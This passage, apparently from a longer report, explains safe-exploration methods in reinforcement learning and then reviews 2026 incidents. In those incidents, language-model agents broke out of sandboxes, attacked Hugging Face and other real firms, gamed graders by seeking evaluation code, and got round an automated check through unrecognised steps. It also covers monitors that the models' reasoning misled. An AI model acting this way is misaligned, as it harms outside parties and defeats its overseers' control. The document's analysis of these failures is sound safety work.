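The same calculation applies to the comparison by Thomas and colleagues, who used Recovery RL as one of their baselines. With the settings they chose for it, Recovery RL would switch to its recovery policy only one to three steps before an inevitable fall, depending on the robot, while their own agents trained on ten-step simulations. They tuned the settings by the procedure in the Recovery RL paper but tried no γ_risk above 0.7, so part of the advantage they report may come from their method looking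 further ahead.

### Comparing an action with the fallback

A fixed danger threshold causes another problem in states that are already risky. Every action there may be above the threshold, so the fallback policy keeps control even when it has no idea how to escape. Wagener and colleagues therefore compare the proposed action with what the fallback would do. Let F(s, a) be the estimated probability of failure if the agent takes action a and then follows the fallback policy, and let F(s, μ) be the estimate if the fallback policy μ acts immediately. The fallback intervenes only if

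F(s, a) − F(s, μ) > η,

where η is a small tolerance. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference on the left an advantage, which gives the method its name.

Suppose η is 0.005. If the fallback has a 2 percent risk of failure and the proposed action has a 3 percent risk, the fallback takes over. If the fallback's risk is 90 percent and the action's is 85 percent, the agent may go ahead and look for an escape that the fallback policy doesn't include. A threshold of 30 percent would have allowed the first action and blocked the second.

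The turbine agent of Hans and colleagues also judged each action by what would happen if the fallback took over next. Wagener and colleagues add a bound on the risk of the whole run. If the estimates are consistent from one step to the next, with a shortfall of at most σ, the discounted probability of failure during training is at most

F(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ).

The fallback has to be reliable only from the starting state. It may be useless elsewhere, because the rule keeps the agent's level of risk close to the fallback's.

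From the agent's point of view, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. This small penalty is enough even if the catastrophe would have come 500 steps later, because the agent receives it as soon as it makes the decisive error. If the original task's rewards are never negative and every state has at least one action that does not trigger the fallback, the best policy never triggers it. The trained policy can then run without the fallback, which is not possible with HIRL or Recovery RL. Its risk may be higher than during training by ε, which measures how far the agent is from the best policy for the modified task.

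In exchange for this safety, the agent may receive up to 2P / (1 − γ) less total reward than another policy would, where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would have triggered the fallback. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum total is 100. If the best policy would have triggered the fallback with 1 percent probability, the agent loses at most 2. At 50 percent, the bound is 100, so the agent could lose all its reward. An overly cautious fallback that classifies every fast route as dangerous can therefore make the agent safe but almost useless.

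Wagener and colleagues report that their agents had far fewer unsafe training runs in simulated robot tasks than agents trained with standard safety methods. The final policies also earned competitive rewards and could run safely without the fallback.

### How small errors add up

The bound also shows how accurate the risk estimates must be. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies single-step errors by 100, so a tolerance η of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the probability of failure. If the estimates of F are off by up to δ, then σ is (1 + γ)δ, and the bound grows by 199δ. An error of 0.1 percentage points can therefore add 20 points, and an error of 0.5 points brings the bound close to 100 percent, where it guarantees almost nothing. These are worst cases, in which every error points in the dangerous direction, but training for reward can lead an agent to exactly those errors, as it did with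 the Road Runner agent.

Planning ahead with a correct model reduces the shortfall σ slowly. Each step multiplies σ by γ, so at γ = 0.99 it takes 69 steps to halve it. If the model is also learned, the additional steps introduce their own errors.

The prediction errors that matter may also differ from those engineers usually measure. Dalal and colleagues found that their prediction network was more accurate when the agent collected data by repeating a single random action throughout each episode than when it changed the action at every step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse. They conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the average accuracy of the predictions.

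*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate danger rather than underestimate it. The critic learns from experience, with an extra training term that raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more dangerous than they probably are. Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated danger is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated danger.

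The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the failure rate that the designer accepts and V is the agent's recent failure rate. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and V = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. It falls as failures become more frequent. When V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no candidate can pass and the agent always takes the one that looks safest. In five simulated tasks, this method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods.

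However, all the candidate actions come from the agent's own policy. If a car's policy proposes only different degrees of acceleration, the safest candidate is the gentlest acceleration, and the car never brakes. A separate fallback policy can supply an action that the agent's policy would not have proposed.

### Where the foresight comes from

A learned safeguard can't protect an agent until the safeguard has been trained, so these methods need earlier experience. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions in each task. An episode ended if the agent broke a limit, and the count of zero violations excludes this phase. Dalal and colleagues point out that in industry a conservative controller would normally take over before any real damage, and that a designer could set a stricter limit while collecting the data.

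Training of the prediction networks in MBHI began with data from 100,000 steps of random actions. To collect enough examples of danger for the blockers, Xu and colleagues also hid the penalty for collisions, so that the agent would not learn too soon to avoid the obstacle, and sometimes started the agent next to it. In the world with the slow-braking puck, an overseer who blocked only the last move before a collision could not have prevented it. Collecting the labels this way with a real machine would cause real collisions unless the machine moved slowly.

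Recovery RL needs recorded violations before it starts. For the gripper task without a moving arm, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained violations. For the surgical robot they supplied 6,000 steps, including 649 with violations, which they collected by steering the instrument towards the nearest obstacle. Without recorded steps, Recovery RL performed much worse in the gripper task, although 1,000 were enough for good results there.

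People can arrange such collisions when the obstacles are plastic and the instrument moves slowly, but not when the obstacles are pedestrians. A designer could stage accidents with dummies or in a simulator, but the critic would learn only about the dangers that someone had thought to stage. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent without such preparation must fail at least a few times.

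## What has been seen in deployed systems and in the training of frontier models

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulators, games and laboratories. With deployed machines and the training runs of the largest language models, a failure can injure someone or damage a company that never agreed to take part. But it is hard to say what a safeguard prevented in these settings, because nobody runs the same data centre or training run twice, once with the safeguard and once without. Most of the evidence also comes from the company whose system was involved, which can report only what it has noticed.

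### Cooling a data centre

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. In 2017 they began letting it control the cooling directly, which they announced in August 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety limits.

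The data-centre operators set these limits. The system checked its chosen actions against them, and a controller in the building then checked the actions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the system still violated a limit, control automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also turn the system off at any time and return to the fixed rules that industrial plants ordinarily use. The handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

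Checking the next action is enough only if the fallback can keep the temperature down from every state the operators' limits permit. Those states would then form a region like the safe one in the gas turbine. The designers had an advantage here over most of the experimenters in the previous section, because their fallback was a familiar technology, not a policy the agent had to learn.

The system also estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded the low-confidence ones. R-max, by contrast, favours the actions it has the least data on. Google's filter made exploration less dangerous, but it also kept the system from testing whether an unfamiliar setting would have been better.

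Gamble and Gao state that the engineers deliberately kept the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings for the sake of safety, and planned to widen the range later. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the earlier recommendations had saved around 40 percent of cooling energy. Direct control saved around 30 percent on average. The two figures may come from different buildings and periods, so the difference between them does not measure the savings given up for safety.

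The savings rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later, measured against the data centres' performance before the system took control. Without a comparable building under the old controls, it is unclear how much of the change the system caused. Gamble and Gao describe the operation as safe, but they don't report how many times limits were broken or the ordinary controls took over, which would be the best evidence about the fallback.

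### When the fallback does the harm

A fallback can cause an injury if the system misjudges what has happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator the following month, the software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

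Engineers had programmed the manoeuvre in advance, so this was not a case of exploration. The dragging was a local catastrophe, since the taxi could have averted it by staying still, but the fallback itself made the taxi move. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, when a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but disastrous with a person under the car. A car therefore has no response that is safe after every crash, unlike a data centre, which can return to its ordinary controls without knowing exactly what went wrong.

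The Cruise case also shows that companies' reports about their own accidents can be unreliable. Cruise's early reports to the regulator omitted the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Language-model agents that explore during training

In 2026, several companies disclosed that language-model agents had acted outside the limits of their tasks. These agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what they can affect. Some of the incidents happened during reinforcement learning, which updates the model based on the results of the agent's attempts. Others happened during evaluations, in which developers measure what a model can do without training it on the results. An agent may try actions with unknown results in an evaluation too, but only the training runs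 involve exploration in the strict sense.

In one training incident at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent had to answer a question about a person using a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that after a successful test, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

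OpenAI says the reward signal already penalised this behaviour. As in the small experiments, a penalty acts only after the agent has taken the forbidden action, and in this case that action affected a computer outside the company.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the agent had reached the internet, safety depended on the response to the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

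In earlier training runs at OpenAI, rewards had strengthened unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes runs in May and June in which agents found ways to communicate with each other and use the internet, although many of their environments permitted neither. An environment consists of a task, the software the agent can use for it and a program that grades the result. OpenAI later reviewed one of these runs and found that agents had searched for hidden files and evaluation code increasingly often as training went on. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a software package, obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Rewarding such behaviour makes the model more likely to try something similar. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have contributed to the attack on another company in July.

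Developers can undo what a model has learned if they notice in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy of the model and changed the environments. This is similar to restarting a game after the agent has died, but restoring an old copy of a model does not repair an outside computer that an agent has already broken into.

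Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulated security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This supports the view that flawed rewards in training can make a model more willing to do harm later. However, another language model simulated the outside systems, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

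### What happened in evaluations

The most serious incident began in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, without the safeguards used in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers and obtained some private data.

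Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had never seen any of its models solve 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to pass, so they gained nothing from the attack.

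Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment other than free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, so the account of exploration in May and June, including the claim that rewards reinforced the behaviour, comes from OpenAI alone.

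Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. In each, an agent had to complete a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The agent was told it had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic reports that each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of its records.

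An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually went on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation, from July, which suggested that the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. Its researchers then edited the Mythos 5 transcript to give clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

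Unclear instructions may have contributed to another incident. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for a test but did not explicitly tell them how they could use it. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during the test.

### Could anyone have seen the harm in a single action?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that checking actions one by one is no longer enough for a model that works alone for hours or days. Its evidence comes from an internal model that OpenAI's staff used under monitoring. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automated check blocked the first attempt, and the model then worked towards the same result through steps that the check did not recognise. In another, it spent an hour getting past a restriction in order to publish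 a result that it should have posted only inside the company. (The public instructions for that task told participants to publish, so the model had conflicting orders.)

The case of the private solutions is the clearest example in these reports of harm that was hard to see in any one action. But the model told the user, and wrote in its chain of thought (its reasoning before acting), that it was trying to get round the check. A monitor that read the chain of thought as well as the action could have recognised the purpose from a single step.

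Many individual actions in the Hugging Face attack were recognisably dangerous. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, which examines the actions of agents in its products, on a set of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of them. An overseer can also recognise the danger when an agent proposes publishing a malicious package. No attentive overseer was checking each step as these agents ran, so they did not have to get past one.

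A harmful action can be hard to recognise even while there is still time to stop it. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by halting the evaluation at any time before the agents broke in. In the terms used for the turbine, the state was recoverable until then, but the company did not notice the danger in time. The malicious package is closer to a non-local catastrophe. Once it was public, other systems could install it even if Anthropic stopped the agent, so preventing all of that harm required intervening before publication. Withdrawing the package afterwards could only limit the damage.

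The table shows how long the companies took to notice or respond.

| Incident | Setting | Discovery and response |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised communication and internet access at OpenAI, from May | Training | A team saw signs in late May, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Evaluation | OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |
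| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April | Evaluation | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Evaluation | About seven months |
| Contact with an outside chatbot, 20 September | Training | OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

The three-month figure appears in a letter to Anthropic published by the office of US Representative Casar. According to the letter, Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and nothing suggests Anthropic's systems would have found the problem unprompted. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious as the four. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how thoroughly a company has searched.

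### Isolation and pauses

Isolation requires the least foresight of any defence, because if an agent cannot affect anything outside its sandbox, nobody has to predict which sequence of actions would do harm there. But like a shield's guarantee, this protection lasts only as long as its assumption holds. The sandboxes in Anthropic's incidents belonged to an outside evaluation partner and were mistakenly open to the internet, while OpenAI's own sandboxes had flaws that nobody at the company knew about.

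Both companies have since added safeguards so that one mistake no longer removes all protection. Business Standard reports that after the September incident, OpenAI installed two independent controls, either of which would have prevented that contact. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber evaluations to stronger sandboxes. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, to state in every prompt what the agent may and may not do, and to make sure the task can be solved. The last requirement removes one reason for an agent to leave the sandbox. This matters because the researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

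Pauses give a company time to repair its training environments before an agent explores them again. In April, before the incidents became known, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, such as broken tasks or rewards an agent could collect by cheating, and fixed those before using them again. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training. After the July disclosures, the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks.

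In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. After the September incident, it paused all activity involving tools for its most capable models, including training and evaluation. It will not resume training the model involved in that incident. OpenAI describes the cost of its August measures as significant but gives no figure.

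### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

OpenAI responded to the long-running model with a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far, not just the latest action. If the sequence suggests that the agent is getting around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and prompts the user to review it. The user can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at this as a task went on.

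OpenAI tested the monitor by repeating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It published no rates, and the comparison with the original runs is imprecise because a repeated run does not always produce the same misbehaviour. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

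In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the decision to take the model out of use but warns that fixing problems one at a time is like sitting on a time bomb. A test built from past failures leaves out dangers that nobody has recorded, as did the data used to train the Road Runner blocker.

OpenAI published its account of the monitor on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Monitors that read the chain of thought already covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate benefits from hindsight because the investigators had improved their monitoring methods using what they learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires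 this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it quickly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of almost 300 an hour. Agents working at that rate could carry out about 150 more actions in those 30 minutes.

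When an agent aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gains internet access, Anthropic's new classifier automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, designed to give the model no incentive to learn to evade the classifier.

Anthropic checked several monitors against its three main incidents. The live classifiers caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions when Claude works autonomously in the company's products, would have stopped two of the three. Monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. In OpenAI's case of the private solutions, the model's reasoning revealed its purpose, but here it misled the monitors, so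 a safeguard also needs evidence of what the agent did.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, with internet access barred. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.
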